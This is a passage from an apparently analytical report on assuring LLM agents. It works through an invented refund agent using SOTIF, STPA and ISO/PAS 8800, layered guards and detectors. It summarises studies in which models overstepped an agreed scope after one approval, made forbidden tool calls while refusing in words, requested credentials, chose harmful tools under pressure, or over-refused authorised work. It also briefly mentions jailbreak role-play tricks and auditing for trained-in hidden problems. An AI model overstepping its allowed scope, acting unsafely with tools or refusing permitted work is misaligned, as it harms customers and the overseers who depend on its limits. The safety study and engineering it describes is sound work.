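A single program could run all three checks one after another. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a program would still have three layers, but with hidden boundaries, so nobody could audit one check without the others. Their claim that three layers are necessary is therefore partly a matter of definition. The argument from timing is also weaker for the refund agent, since most of what the checks need is in the email and the order database before the agent acts. Keeping the checks separate is still good advice, because the retailer can then measure how often each one fails.

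Those failure rates lead to a figure for the whole system. Suppose that the three layers fail with probabilities of at most e1, e2 and e3 when their assumptions hold. If anything goes wrong, one layer must be the first to fail. The user layer is first with a probability of at most e1, the operational layer with at most e2 and the functional layer with at most e3. Only one layer can be first, so the chance of any failure is at most the sum of the three, and all the guarantees hold with probability at least

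1 − (e1 + e2 + e3).

With failure rates of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 percent, the result is at least 98.8 percent. For 10,000 emails a day, this allows an average of up to 120 failures a day, 100 of them in the user layer. Perfecting the other two layers would remove only 20, so the retailer should work on the user layer first.

The calculation holds even if the layers' failures are correlated. If all three use the same model and tend to fail on the same emails, the true result is better than the formula indicates. However, the formula depends on correct failure rates. If the operational layer failed 2 percent of the time instead of the assumed 0.1 percent, the guarantee would drop to 96.9 percent, or up to 310 failures a day. Confirming a rate below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, as it did for the first assumption in the specimen record. Such tests are hard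 to collect from agents because each step depends on the steps before it, so a thousand steps from one long run don't count as a thousand independent tests. The formula also doesn't cover requests that violate the user layer's assumption, such as an email from a hijacked customer account.

Bensalem and colleagues give a worked example with what they call illustrative success rates of 95, 90 and 92 percent, which yield a floor of only 77 percent. The 90 percent is for a purpose-built checker of the robot's surroundings. For comparison, they cite *OffTopicEval*, which states that large models miss 12.24 percent of unrelated questions and 70.72 percent of laundered ones. The second number appears to be an error in *OffTopicEval* itself. In its results table, the three large models missed 83 percent of laundered questions on average, and 70.72 is the difference between that rate and the rate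 for unrelated questions.

### Small domains and fallible detectors

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contains an earlier version of the idea. Bloomfield and Rushby put little trust in AI components and prefer to surround them with simpler guards that engineers can fully understand. A single guard for a whole car would intervene too often and too roughly, for instance by braking hard for a cardboard box, so they propose several guards, each with its own small operational design domain, or "micro-ODD". One guard might use radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, while another might use cameras and speed control on a highway. A detector recognises the current conditions and selects the guard.

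The refund agent could have small domains too. If an email thread contains one order number, a guard checks that the refund is for that order. If the thread contains none, another guard checks that the sender has placed only one order in the past month. Threads with two or more order numbers go to staff. The detector only counts order numbers, so it doesn't need AI.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers must also assure the detector, and they think its task may be simple enough to make this possible. Perception in general is harder to assure. A guard without AI has only crude perception, and nobody yet knows how to assure one with good perception. Adding a second AI system gives only limited help, because both systems can fail on the same hard cases.

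Detectors that judge a text's topic usually depend on a language model. The help desk of a protein-structure archive, described in *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026), screens incoming messages by calling a small language model. In a trial reported in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), an agent seldom recognised that a requested type of molecule was outside its scope, though the trial had only ten such questions. Neutral wording easily got past filters that looked for suspicious intent. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a gate that learns only from in-scope requests, and warns that it may wrongly reject some groups of users more often than others. At the retailer, these might be customers who write in a second language.

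### Handing the case to a person

When a check finds that a case is outside the scope, the agent needs somewhere to send it. A self-driving car has to reach a safe stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition, before it hands the case over. The refund agent can stop immediately and pass the email on, because an email can wait until the morning.

The number of staff this takes depends on the detector. Suppose 300 of the retailer's 10,000 daily emails are outside the validated scope. A detector that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others sends 285 emails to staff correctly and 194 by mistake. The agent still handles 15 that it shouldn't. At three minutes an email, the staff have 24 hours of work a day, enough for three full-time employees. A stricter detector would let fewer than 15 through but send more emails to staff.

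The employee needs the whole thread, the reason for the handover and a list of what the agent has already done. Without that list, she might send a replacement lamp to a customer who has just received a refund.

Her answer needs limits too. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of people who test computer security with the help of language models, describes a model that proposed testing a network outside the agreed scope. The human tester selected that option, and the model treated this as permission. It continued even after recognising that the network was outside the original scope, because it relied on that approval. The retailer could reduce this risk by making each approval valid for only one refund of one order at a stated sum. It should also store the approval in the payments software, where the model can't reinterpret it.

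### Wrong boundaries and lost work

Enforcement keeps an agent inside whatever boundary its owner chose, even a bad one. The retailer might block every Polish email and still have a problem with long tasks, where the agent in the specimen record made a mistake in 1 in 80 emails. Hong and colleagues' result of zero violations has the same limitation, because it covers only the rules they wrote and can't show whether a rule was missing.

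Deciding which rules to write takes more work than programming them. Hong and colleagues' automated hazard analysis for the medical-records agent produced 5,138 candidate requirements, and they sampled 4 percent of them to keep the study manageable. Of the 80 agent-safety benchmarks they reviewed, 85 percent stated no verifiable requirements. One benchmark for customer-management software expected the agent to refuse a question about a sales lead as a breach of privacy but to answer a nearly identical question in another task, so no rule could satisfy both. In SOTIF terms, most rules deal with hazards that somebody has already identified. A cap on the daily total is an exception, since it limits the loss whatever the cause.

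Tight limits can also make an agent less useful. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses matched pairs of tasks in which one looks risky but is authorised and the other looks routine but is unauthorised. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5 percent of the unauthorised actions but completed only 28.7 percent of the authorised tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked 99.9 percent and completed 40.4 percent. A version of Qwen3.8-27B without the usual safety training completed 90.2 percent but blocked only 66.4 percent.

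The caution in these tests came mostly from the models' own judgement, so the results count against relying on that judgement at least as much as against fixed limits. The trade-off can also be eased. Yang and colleagues added a small module that revises the agent's reasoning before each action, which improved both figures on average, by 18.2 percentage points for authorised tasks and 5.4 for blocking.

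Hong and colleagues found that fixed rules did not reduce success on benchmark tasks, but a business also has to deal with the customers its rules exclude. Bensalem and colleagues leave the question open, and concede that a layer could meet its guarantee by blocking every action. The invented retailer's rule about order numbers creates little extra work, because it sends perhaps ten threads a day to staff. Restricting the agent to German and English creates much more once the Polish shop opens. If 800 Polish emails arrive each day, answering them by hand takes 40 hours of staff time a day, and the retailer will be tempted to lift the restriction before anyone has tested the agent in Polish.

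## Can the scenarios an open-ended model will meet be listed and classified?

Most of the retailer's rules guard against situations that somebody at the shop has thought of, so their usefulness depends largely on how complete a list of situations can be. The four views disagree about this. Engineers who assess one application at a time expect to write a list for each product. Those who want suppliers to state assumptions of use think a provider can write one in advance for a narrow use. The large providers doubt that anyone can list even the uses of a general model. Supporters of enforcement hope to depend less on the list, because a limit on payments works whatever the email contains.

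Developers who follow SOTIF need a list of scenarios because they sort them by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The hypothetical refund agent is a fairly easy test of this method because it has one job and three tools.

### A SOTIF analysis of the refund agent

The analysis begins with the agent's function. The agent handles emails in German or English from private customers, each about one order less than two years old. It decides under the shop's rules whether the customer is owed a refund of up to 200 euros. It then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the email to staff, and tells the customer the result.

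Three hazards follow from this function:

- The shop pays money it does not owe.
- A customer who is owed money does not get it, or is told that it is coming when it isn't.
- Somebody receives personal details that they should not have.

None of these is a physical injury, so SOTIF again applies only by analogy. However, Ahlbrecht and colleagues mention researchers who want harm to be interpreted more broadly, even for vehicles.

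The next step is to look for the conditions and weaknesses that could cause each hazard. The table shows what the invented retailer might find in an afternoon.

| Triggering condition | Functional insufficiency | Hazardous action | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thread quotes two order numbers | Performance: the model picks the wrong order | Refunds the coffee machine instead of the lamp | Restrict: send such threads to staff |
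| A customer writes "Lovely lamp, all forty pieces of it" | Performance: the model reads irony as praise | Thanks the customer and pays nothing | Improve: add ironic emails to the tests and change the model or instructions until it passes |
| A strike delays 2,000 parcels by a day | Specification: the rules say "refund late goods", with no exception for goods still on their way | Refunds parcels that arrive the next morning | Restrict: suspend refunds for lateness when more than 200 parcels are late |
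| One glass in a set of six is broken | Specification: the rules do not mention partial refunds | Refunds the whole set | Restrict: send partial claims to staff |
| The payments tool refuses a refund because the customer's card has expired | Specification: the instructions do not cover refused payments | Writes that the money is on its way | Improve: ordinary software sends the confirmation once the payment has gone through |
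| A warehouse employee forwards 20 complaints in one email to clear a backlog | Specification: the designers assumed one order per email | Refunds the first order and reports all 20 as done | Prevent misuse: reject emails from the shop's own addresses, with an explanation |

During the strike, the agent follows its rules exactly, and nothing in the table is a malfunction. If the average parcel costs 30 euros, the extra refunds come to 60,000 euros. Added to a normal day's 300,000, that makes 360,000, which is below the retailer's daily cap of 400,000, so no alarm goes off. A team that looked only for software bugs or model errors would miss this case.

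Four of the six rows are gaps in the specification, which the retailer can close without changing the model. A better model might handle the broken glass more sensibly, but the retailer still has to decide what a customer is owed when one glass of six is broken. The warehouse employee's email is foreseeable misuse. He means no harm, and the agent's designers could have predicted that someone would use it this way.

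The measures are useful too. Software teams usually try to fix a failure, but three of the measures restrict the agent instead, and the shop could introduce each restriction the same day.

### Where the method runs out

No row in the table leads to the third hazard, the disclosure of personal details. Even if a few more hours of work filled this gap, there are five reasons to think that the list would remain incomplete in ways that a car maker's would not.

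**The model has no single intended function.** An insufficiency is a shortfall from intended behaviour. The retailer has specified the intended behaviour for refunds, but the model can do far more. Suppose a customer ends his email by asking, "Can I glue the socket and keep using the lamp?" The model can produce a confident answer, and a wrong one could give him an electric shock. The retailer never specified any behaviour for repair advice, so there is no standard to compare the answer with.

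For a vehicle, Ahlbrecht and colleagues can list seven manoeuvres, such as stopping, changing lane and following another road user. They pair each manoeuvre with the conditions in which it would be right, then vary both using keywords such as "not provided" or "too early". The refund agent has only three tools, but one of them sends a reply, which can contain any text.

The retailer could add "no repair advice" to its specification, but it would then need to consider legal advice, product recommendations and comments on the courier. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), engineers use machine learning mostly because they can't specify the operating domain well.

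**Language has no settled list of dimensions.** People who describe driving conditions agree on many dimensions, such as weather, road type and time of day. Engineers still cannot enumerate every driving situation, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out. The car industry divides the possible inputs with classification trees, but these are too simple for a complex domain.

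The retailer might classify its emails by language, length and number of orders. Suppose the agent does badly when customers report a promise, as in "your colleague said on the phone that I'd get my money back". Such emails may be short or long and in either language, so they would be spread across the retailer's categories, and each category would look only slightly unreliable.

Researchers who test agents also have trouble classifying scenarios. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) compares two studies of household agents, one covering indoor object handling and the other including outdoor navigation. The survey proposes placing every claim within a hierarchy of domains and tasks. That would help readers compare claims, but they still couldn't tell from "online retail, refunds, damaged goods" whether a claim covers cases involving reported promises.

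The domain can also be derived from data instead of lists drawn up by experts, and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) develops a mathematical framework for doing so. Data can show combinations that no expert would think of, and the retailer has years of customer emails to use. But customers wrote those emails to human staff, and people may write differently once they know that a machine reads their messages.

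**Harm can come from a sequence of acceptable steps.** *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user enters an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to his colleagues reveals the reason. Reading the calendar, moving a meeting and notifying the people invited are all part of the agent's job.

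The refund agent could do something similar. A woman who has left her husband orders a lamp for her new flat, and it arrives broken. She complains from the email address the couple used to share. The agent looks up the order, pays the refund and sends a confirmation that quotes the delivery address to identify the order. Her husband can now read where she lives. This is the missing third hazard, and each step leading to it would pass a test on its own.

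ISO 21448 defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes and allows for several triggering conditions acting together, but the number of possible sequences makes them difficult to list. An agent with three tools and up to eight calls per email can make those calls in 9,840 possible orders, even without counting differences in what the calls contain.

**The model's own tendencies can be the source of the hazard.** In the snow-covered kerb example, the trigger lies outside the vehicle. But suppose training has taught the refund agent's model to please people, so it pays refunds a little more readily when a customer is unhappy. Nearly everyone who writes to a refund department is unhappy, so the "triggering condition" would cover most of the agent's work, and listing it would not help anyone find the problem.

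Such tendencies differ between models. *Read and Ignore* (2026) let agents choose their own activities in simulated public-service settings and in an empty environment. The agents produced something or set themselves a task in 18.7 percent of runs with a setting and 16.0 percent without, a difference that could be chance. The models differed more than the four settings did, and the same three models were the most productive with and without a setting. These rates do not apply to the refund agent, which has a definite task, but the results suggest that a list of situations can leave out much of what determines an agent's behaviour.

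Analysts can list a model's tendency as a hazard once they know about it. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines a language model that controls a car by voice command, and treats the model's refusals as a hazardous failure. Refusing is a safety feature in most chat assistants, but it is dangerous when a driver needs the car to act. The analysis also covers long delays and cases where a command about speed produces a sideways manoeuvre. The sample of 30 is large enough to show that these failures occur, but too small to estimate how often.

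**Attackers look for untested cases.** Snow falls without regard to what engineers have tested, but a fraudster can search for what they missed. He can send the refund agent 50 versions of the same false complaint, see which one gets paid and share it. If an odd phrase that fools the agent appeared by accident in one email in 100,000, the retailer would receive it about once every ten days. If someone then posted it in an online forum, it might arrive 100 times a day.

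The scope statement of ISO (2022) excludes cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. Car makers handle security under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The boundary is hard to draw for the refund agent. Suppose a customer who changed her mind about a lamp writes "damaged" because she has heard that this gets a refund faster. Her email could be foreseeable misuse, feature abuse or ordinary fraud, and the retailer needs a measure against it whichever it is.

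### Narrowing the task and adding a security analysis

The usual response is to narrow the application until the list of scenarios is workable. Doshi and colleagues study single-task agents because the wide scope of a general-purpose agent makes it hard to write precise safety requirements.

The retailer could replace free-form emails with a web form. Customers would choose an order, one of four reasons and one of two languages, and the software would fill in one of three price bands, three ages of order and three delivery states. The retailer could test each of the 216 possible combinations many times. Customers could no longer report promises or ask about glue.

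But an ordinary program could process such a form, and the retailer would no longer need a language model. The model is valuable because customers can write whatever they like, but this freedom also makes the list incomplete. Most real designs will fall between a fixed form and free text. For example, the form might collect the order number and the reason, with a text box for anything else, and the agent could draft replies to what customers write in the box without being able to make payments.

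Deliberate attacks require a second analysis alongside SOTIF's, which can use the same format. *SafeAgent* (2025) describes agent risks by their outcome, the unsafe action that causes it, and the scenario that leads to the action. The user's instruction in that scenario may be normal, under-specified or malicious. The retailer could add a column for intent to its table and go through every row again, asking how someone might cause the condition on purpose. Anyone can write an email that quotes two order numbers, though a strike is difficult to arrange.

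Searching for possible attacks has to differ from searching for possible accidents, because attackers adapt to whatever measures the shop introduces. A list of attacks describes what people have tried so far, so it goes out of date faster than a list of accidents.

### Starting from the action

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start with the commands a system can give and ask when each would be unsafe, before considering what the system might encounter. ISO 21448's appendix names STPA as one method suitable for use in a SOTIF analysis.

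The *STPA Handbook* sets out four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss can be anything that matters to the people concerned, including money and privacy. Next, they draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. They then examine each command for unsafe uses. Finally, they work out why each unsafe use might happen.

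The third step is the distinctive one. The handbook gives four ways a command can be unsafe, shown here for one command, the invented refund agent's request for a payment.

| How the command can be unsafe | Payment request in the invented refund agent |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The goods arrived broken and the customer complained in time, but the agent requests no payment |
| The controller gives it | The agent requests a payment for a lamp that staff have already replaced |
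| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent requests the payment before it has read the order |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, because a payment is a single act |

Nobody had thought of the case in the second row while going through unusual emails, because the email in it is ordinary. In the fourth step, the analysts ask why the agent would pay. They find that staff record replacements in a warehouse system that the agent can't read, so the agent has no feedback about them. The remedy is to have the payments tool block refunds for any order with a replacement on record. This works whether an email is ironic, written in Polish or fraudulent, so the retailer doesn't need a list of the emails that could cause the problem.

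Doshi and colleagues take the same idea further for their calendar agent. They ask who is affected, what those people value and what losing it would look like, and turn the answers into rules on the order of tool calls and the movement of data. For example, immediately after changing an event, the agent must send one email to every invitee, and an email must leave out anything private to people other than its recipient. They then model the tools formally and use software to check every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software soon finds a leak without the rules but finds none once they are added, and the agent can still reschedule meetings.

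The check covers a model of the tools, and it assumes that every piece of data carries the right label. In the shared-inbox case, somebody would need to have labeled the woman's new address as private from a person who can read her email. The retailer could avoid that problem with a cruder rule that no reply may contain an address.

The analysis still has to consider scenarios, because they supply the contexts in which commands are unsafe. According to the handbook, every unsafe command needs a context, since a command that was always unsafe would never have been built in. Somebody has to think of each context, such as "already replaced". Ahlbrecht and colleagues note that STPA has no systematic way to specify operating conditions, and they add a separate step for it. Contexts for a payment are far easier to list than emails, since they concern orders, money and stock. For the command "send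 a reply", both the contexts and the possible contents are as open-ended as language.

STPA can also miss problems. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a 2014 mailing-list post, discusses an example from a book by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA. Another researcher analysed the example with a formal modelling language and found problems that STPA had missed. Someone else then began an analysis by a third method and found more. This is only an anecdote, but the example is much smaller than a language model.

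Researchers have begun to apply STPA to the most capable models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies eight system-level hazards. One resulting constraint is that safeguards must always match the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. Engineers can write this constraint without knowing the model's future goals or actions, but they need good measurements of its capabilities to enforce it.

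### Letting AI search for failures

Software might find scenarios that people fail to think of. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) describes a system that searches for the conditions in which a specialised model fails. The system works without access to the model's training data or internal design.

People give the system a set of categories and the options in each. A language model picks one option from every category, and other software turns those choices into a test input, such as an image. The system runs the model under test and records whether it failed. For each category, a statistical method called a Gaussian process estimates how likely failure is at untested points, and how uncertain that estimate is. The language model usually chooses the next test, but in a fixed share of steps the system overrides its choice using the statistical estimate.

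Martin and colleagues first tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits in ten colours, which gives 100 combinations. They deliberately created weaknesses by removing every 7, everything in cyan, or ten random combinations from the training data. The system did much better with a missing digit or colour than with the random gaps, because it could detect and follow a pattern. When the statistical estimate never overrode the language model, the search finished faster but was no longer guaranteed to cover all the combinations.

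The second trial used a real system that detects other aircraft in camera images. The categories were time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather, with 1,440 possible combinations. The search found failures faster than random testing.

AutoODD thus searches a given set of categories efficiently, but it does not generate the categories. Given the retailer's three headings, it might find that the model handles long German emails about two orders badly. It could not find that reported promises are a problem unless somebody had already made them a category. Martin and colleagues leave to future work searches with an open vocabulary, which would not need an expert to define the categories.

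*ProbeLLM* searches for weaknesses in general language models without using fixed categories, dividing its tests between unexplored areas and areas where it has already found failures. It then groups the individual failures into broader types. This is closer to what the retailer needs, because it is easier to write a rule for a type such as "misreads reported promises" than for a hundred separate mistakes. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generates test scenarios for agents from a list of risk types, including small errors that build up over many steps and goals that gradually change into different ones. The list covers two of the gaps in the SOTIF table, but people had to think of the types.

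AI agents can also look for hidden tendencies. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent investigated a model into which researchers had deliberately trained a problem. It found the problem in only 13 percent of attempts, and it tended to hold on to its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42 percent. These results date from the period of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, so current agents may well do better. A second agent, which built tests for behaviours that researchers described, told altered models from unaltered ones in 88 percent of runs. It failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviours, which a human team is also most likely to overlook.

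The tool that searches for failures needs its own analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and finds hazards such as unlogged model calls, or two parts of an analysis that come from different model versions. If the retailer used the same model to run the agent and to look for its failures, the search might also miss the problems that the agent misses.

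### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

The car industry has extended its methods to machine learning. In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on road vehicles and AI that supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the specification and works through an example.

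Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from several sources, including a definition of its possible inputs and the insufficiencies found in operation. They also manage the data as a product with its own life cycle, from requirements through testing to maintenance, and link each safety requirement to requirements on the data. In *Safety Engineering Challenges in LLM Era*, Ramesh highlights the new notion of a "data set insufficiency", which lets engineers record that the training data lacked, for example, cyan digits. After release, developers have to monitor the system and get any modified version approved again before it returns to use.

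Abbaspour and colleagues use the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The hazard arises when the car is on a similar-looking road beside a motorway, misidentifies it as the motorway and offers the feature. Their requirements for the component that classifies the road include at least 99 percent correct classifications, at most one false classification in ten hours, and accuracy that varies by no more than 2 percent between urban, suburban and rural areas. They present these figures as a proof of concept.

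A limit on variation that suits one task can be far too loose for another. In the specimen record for the refund agent, the failure rate was 1 in 500 for English and 1 in 200 for German, so accuracy was 99.8 and 99.5 percent. The agent would easily meet a 2 percent limit on variation in accuracy, even though it fails two and a half times as often in German.

The specification leaves out much of what an integrator of a general model would want. According to ISO (2024), it covers AI in series-production road vehicles and does not detail particular methods, such as deep neural networks. It gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. It also does not cover the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, though developers may use it as a reference where their own field has no guidance. The retailer could do that, but because it has no access to the data used to develop the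 model, it could apply the data life cycle only to its own test emails.

Ramesh, a General Motors researcher giving his own views, points out that both older car standards predate generative AI. The group working on the next version of ISO/PAS 8800 is considering whether to include systems based on language models.

### An experiment that could settle it

Several independent teams could partly test whether people can list an agent's hazards well enough by analysing the same agent and comparing what they find.

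The chemical industry has done this. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, report on seven European teams that each analysed the same ammonia storage plant between 1998 and 2001. The teams received the same documents, visited the site once and could put questions to its staff. Some reasoned back from possible accidents, some forward from the failure of single devices, and some used checklists. Their selected scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events. (Their estimates of how often the same accident would happen were sometimes more than a thousandfold apart.)

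That result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to list scenarios in advance, but the dangers of ammonia have long been well understood, and a storage tank, unlike an agent, does not take on new tasks. *Benchmark risk analysis models*, a Dutch comparison, found that participants' results differed more where the method was less well described, and no method for agents is yet as settled as the ones those participants used.

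Six teams could each receive the refund agent's configuration, the same 2,000 old emails and a copy of the payments tool that moves no money. Only three would use automated search. After a month, each team would hand in a list of hazards and the rules it would enforce. The retailer would then run the agent for half a year, with staff checking every action, and compare the agent's mistakes with the lists. The same teams could repeat the exercise on a general office assistant built on the same model, with access to email, files and a calendar.

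If all six lists included the serious mistakes at the shop but not those in the office, that would favour assessing narrow applications one at a time. If most of the serious mistakes at the shop appeared on one list or none, SOTIF's sorting of scenarios would be a poor basis for saying what anyone has validated, even for a simple agent. The teams' rules should be scored separately from their lists, because a rule may stop a mistake that the team did not foresee. If the rules did much better than the lists, the retailer would benefit from spending less time imagining possible emails and more time deciding what the payments tool will accept.

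## Does evidence about a model hold for the agent built on it?

Somebody has to test an agent in the situations listed for it, but the invented retailer could skip much of that work if a provider's results for the model also held for the refund agent. Evidence from experiments in 2026 is mixed. Some results changed by less than one percentage point when a researcher put the same models inside other software, but others changed by more than 40 points after researchers added three sentences to the instructions.

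### Refusing in words while acting

AI companies have mostly trained and tested refusals on text. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) examined whether a model that refuses a harmful request in text also refrains from using its tools. They tested six models in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. In each field the model had four or five simulated tools, which returned invented records containing planted personal details.

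Each field had seven requests that a model should refuse. Five of the seven used a known trick for getting round safeguards, such as asking the model to play a character who ignores the rules. Each field also had two control requests for permitted data. Each request came in two wordings, one naming the tools and the other describing only the goal. With three sets of instructions, three levels of enforcement and three repetitions, this gave 17,420 usable runs.

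Separate programs scored each run's actions and text. One compared every tool call with fixed rules, and a run counted as safe in its actions only if the model attempted no forbidden call. The other searched the model's final message for refusals such as "I cannot" and for the planted details. A run counted as safe in its text if the message contained a refusal and none of those details. Cartagena and Teixeira call a run a gap if it was safe in its text but not in its actions.

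The neutral instructions told the model only to use its tools to help. A second version added a safety reminder to check that each action was authorised and to explain any refusal. A third version encouraged the model to call all relevant tools before responding.

| Model | No forbidden call: neutral | No forbidden call: safety reminder | No forbidden call: tools encouraged | Gap rate, in the same order |
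|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 2%, 1%, 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 21%, 7%, 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 4%, 5%, 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 4%, 7%, 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 8%, 6%, 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 7%, 4%, 8% |

The reminder helped every model by 15 to 42 points, but 219 gaps remained with it. Most gap rates are low because the models often did not refuse in words, so a low rate does not indicate safety. Under the instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 cases (79 percent) where it refused in words. For Claude the figure was 7 percent.

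Claude's lead comes largely from not using tools. It made no tool call in 74 percent of the neutral runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time. A refund agent has to use tools to open orders, so Claude's 80 percent would be a poor guide to its behaviour in that role.

A gap between a model's words and its actions can be less serious than it sounds. The program scored the message that came after all the tool calls, so a model might have opened the records, noticed that they were sensitive and then declined to pass them on. That is better than leaking patient records, but if the model has issued a refund, the money has already gone. The words and actions came from the same run, so the gap does not measure the difference between a chat test and an agent test. It does show that an integrator who monitors only an agent's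 messages will miss many forbidden actions.

The rates are weak evidence about real deployments. The simulated tools required no password and returned everything. In four of the six fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden. Every request was a single message in English, and most were attacks, whereas most people who write to a refund department are asking for a refund.

One run shows why the access controls around a model matter. Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it but requested four secret credentials anyway, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. That run did have controls, and they blocked the request. Across the experiment, blocking made no detectable difference to how often the models attempted such requests, but under neutral instructions it reduced leaks of personal details by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model.

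### The same request with and without tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 384 harmful requests each in plain chat, then gave the same models matching requests with tools switched on. They counted how many of the requests that a model refused in chat led to a forbidden tool call once it had tools.

The share was 10 percent for Command R 7B, 13 for Gemma 3 27B, 23 for Llama 3.1 70B, 29 for Mistral 7B and 52 for Qwen3-14B. Most refusals carried over for four of the five models, but an integrator could not have identified those four from the chat results. Llama and Qwen each refused about three quarters of the harmful requests in chat, yet Qwen's share was more than twice Llama's. A safety reminder in the instructions cut Gemma's share from 25 percent to 3, but Mistral's only from 25 to 23.

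Some of the difference may come from wording, because the versions with tools also mentioned the tools by name. Command R's figure is good partly because it seldom used tools, even for harmless requests.

A good record of refusing requests without tools doesn't seem to protect a model from failing more often when it has tools. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, tools raised the rate of failed refusals on all three sets of test requests, by 5.7 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 13.6 to 18.1 percent, and AdaReasoner, a much smaller model, went from 66.3 to 71.2 percent. The results without tools ranked these two models correctly but slightly understated how often both failed with tools, so they would be enough for choosing between the models but not for estimating how many failures to expect.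 *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) likewise finds that refusing in text is only partly linked to making safe tool calls, and that the link differs by model.

### Changing only the surrounding software

The software that passes text to a model, runs its tools and feeds back the results is called a scaffold or harness. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, kept six models fixed and varied the scaffold. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds:

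- a step-by-step scaffold, in which the model could reason and call simple tools before answering
- a critic scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticised the draft answer
- a splitting scaffold, in which the model divided the question into parts, separate copies answered them and a final call combined the answers

Gringras registered the plan in advance and analysed 60,112 answers. The step-by-step and critic scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin the plan had set for treating results as equivalent. This is the best evidence so far that results for a model can hold for an agent built on it.

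The splitting scaffold lowered the share by 7.3 points because most of the questions were multiple choice and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the copies were answering a different kind of question. Even without a scaffold, changing the format from multiple choice to free text moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the tests, though part of that difference comes from scoring the two formats differently.

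The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, the splitting scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8, which averages to an improvement of only 1 point.

The encouraging results are also limited in scope. The tools in the step-by-step scaffold were a calculator, a text search and a notepad, and the models used a tool in 3,517 of 14,441 recorded runs. In the other three quarters, the agent answered in one go, much as it would in a chat. No tool could make a payment or delete anything. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work.

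Renaming a tool can change how an agent behaves. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave agents a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same job, made the safe one keep failing, and put the agents under pressure, such as deadlines. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8 percent for choosing the harmful tool when the tool's name made the danger obvious, and 59.3 percent when the name sounded harmless, although the tool's function and warnings were the same. If an engineer at the invented retailer renamed the payments tool from "pay refund" to "complete case", that would be a reason to test the agent again, even though she would probably regard the change as tidying up.

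Ability scores also depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of game-like puzzles. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the organisation behind the test measured a score of 63 percent for OpenAI's model with one harness and 99 percent with another. OpenAI's announcement gives 99.9 percent.

When the scaffold changes, model rankings are sometimes more stable than scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates the agreement between model rankings under different scaffolds, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The estimate is 0.85 for one benchmark and 0.15 for another, though the low figure is very uncertain. An integrator also cannot assume that a harness that suits one model will suit another. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a harness built for one model's security work raised a second model's success rate by 24.5 points and lowered a third's by 12.2.

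### Voting questions and missing files

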